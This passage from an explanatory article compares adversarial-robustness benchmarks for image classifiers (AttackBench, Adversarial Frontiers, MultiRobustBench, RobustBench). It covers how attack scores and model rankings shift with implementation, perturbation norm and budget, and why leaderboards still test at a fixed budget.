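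*AttackBench* uses these curves to score attacks. It compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allows each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Combining the smallest change that any attack found for each image gives a best-known curve. If A is the area under one attack's curve, A* the area under the best-known curve, ρ₀ the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, the attack's score is

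$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that matches the best-known curve scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores zero. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%, although they were designed for a fixed budget. FGSM scored 62.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

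An attack's score depended as much on the software as on the algorithm. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. The toolbox's version used five random starts by default instead of one. The extra runs used up the permitted passes through the model at large perturbation sizes, so the search ended before it had tried smaller sizes. Restarts can therefore weaken an attack when the total computation is fixed.

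A full curve also exposes failures that a test at one perturbation size can miss. One ℓ∞ attack in the Foolbox library broke only 42.9% of the CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the perturbation.

### How much the order changes

*AttackBench* ranks attacks, so it gives no direct evidence about how models rank. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 test images for each, and ranked the models at each of ten perturbation budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places over the range of budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places.

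These changes in rank make a leaderboard seem less stable than it probably is. The CIFAR-10 set mixes networks trained for four different norms, whose curves are more likely to differ in shape. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models, both for ImageNet, whose curves crossed above the usual budget. Most of the other ℓ∞ changes presumably occur at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy affects the order more.

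They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve. The score divides a model's area by that of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model in the set. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the score ranks models in almost the same order as AutoAttack at 8/255. Of the 190 pairs of models, only three switch order, and another five are tied at 8/255. A network by Gowal and colleagues rises from third place to first, but it was only 13 images behind the two leaders at 8/255. With 1,000 images, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the change at the top may be due to chance.

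Changing the norm affects the rankings much more than changing the perturbation size. The table gives the ranks by area of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values the attacker changes.

| Network | Norm used in training | ℓ∞ rank | ℓ2 rank | ℓ1 rank | ℓ0 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 1 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Rade, first network | ℓ∞ | 9 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
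| Rade, second network | ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The two Rade networks have the same architecture, so the choice of training norm probably explains much of the difference between them. Robustness under one norm need not carry over to another, partly because each norm's usual budget allows changes that the other's does not. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, well over the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an ℓ2 attacker can spend that whole budget on a single value, changing it by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

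Scionis and colleagues also suggest saving computation by rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 passes per image is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. This works for a ranking based on their set of attacks, since more passes can only lower the new model's curve. Early rejection does not prove which model is more robust, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve further. Their attacks all use gradients, so the method is also unreliable for models with gradient masking.

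### Nine kinds of attack at once

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranked 16 CIFAR-10 models over nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. Three of the types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The others shift pixels (two types), change colours, alter the image's JPEG encoding (two types), or limit the change by a measure of visual similarity.

Because some attacks are much harder to resist than others, Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack. The average of these ratios, multiplied by 100, is the model's main score. The MultiRobustBench website also has a worst-case table, which uses the lowest ratio instead of the average.

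Dai and colleagues tested two models from RobustBench, both trained with a method by Rebuffi and colleagues that was then the top performer in its single-norm ranking. By average score across Dai and colleagues' attacks, the version trained for ℓ∞ ranked only seventh of 16 models, while the version trained for ℓ2 ranked second with 65.44. A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together ranked first with 67.76. The ℓ∞ version still had the highest score of all 16 on one of the pixel-shifting attacks, which it had not been trained on.

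The worst-case order is different again. The models ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score took the top three places, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Every model did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

Larger networks help on RobustBench, but they did not reliably help here. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes against ℓ∞ attacks and found that the two smaller ones scored higher over the nine attack types. Adding a million synthetic training images improved the average score but made little difference to the worst-case score.

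These rankings also depend on the benchmark designers' choices, and a different selection of attacks could change the order. The average gives every attack type and strength equal weight, and the ℓ∞ budgets go up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit.

### Why leaderboards still use a fixed budget

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to measure robustness on well-defined tasks as accurately as possible with a reasonable amount of computation. Fixing the maximum perturbation size helps limit computation because AutoAttack can stop once it finds any error within that size, whereas a minimum-norm search must keep looking for a smaller change. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image under ℓ∞, depending on the model, compared with a limit of 12,000 for their largest set of attacks. Dai and colleagues found that running 180 attacks per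 model took too much computation for large networks or ImageNet.

Testing at a single budget can also give more accurate results at that budget. Scionis and colleagues tested their largest set of attacks on 13 models they had not used to choose the attacks. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, the set matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of these models, and on average it left accuracy 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack did.

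Testing every network at the same perturbation size makes results from different papers comparable, and most networks on the ℓ∞ table were trained for about 8/255. If one network was trained for 2/255 and another for 8/255, a test at either size partly measures which size each was trained for. A plot of accuracy against perturbation size shows both results, but the reader still has to decide which matters more. Ranking networks by the area under this curve gives equal weight to every size up to the point where the best network's curve reaches zero, including sizes large enough to change what an image shows.

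The main weakness of a fixed budget is that training can fit it too closely, as the sudden collapse in the MNIST network's accuracy just above 0.3 suggests. Testing the leading models at two or three other budgets would detect such a collapse with far less computation than a full curve requires.
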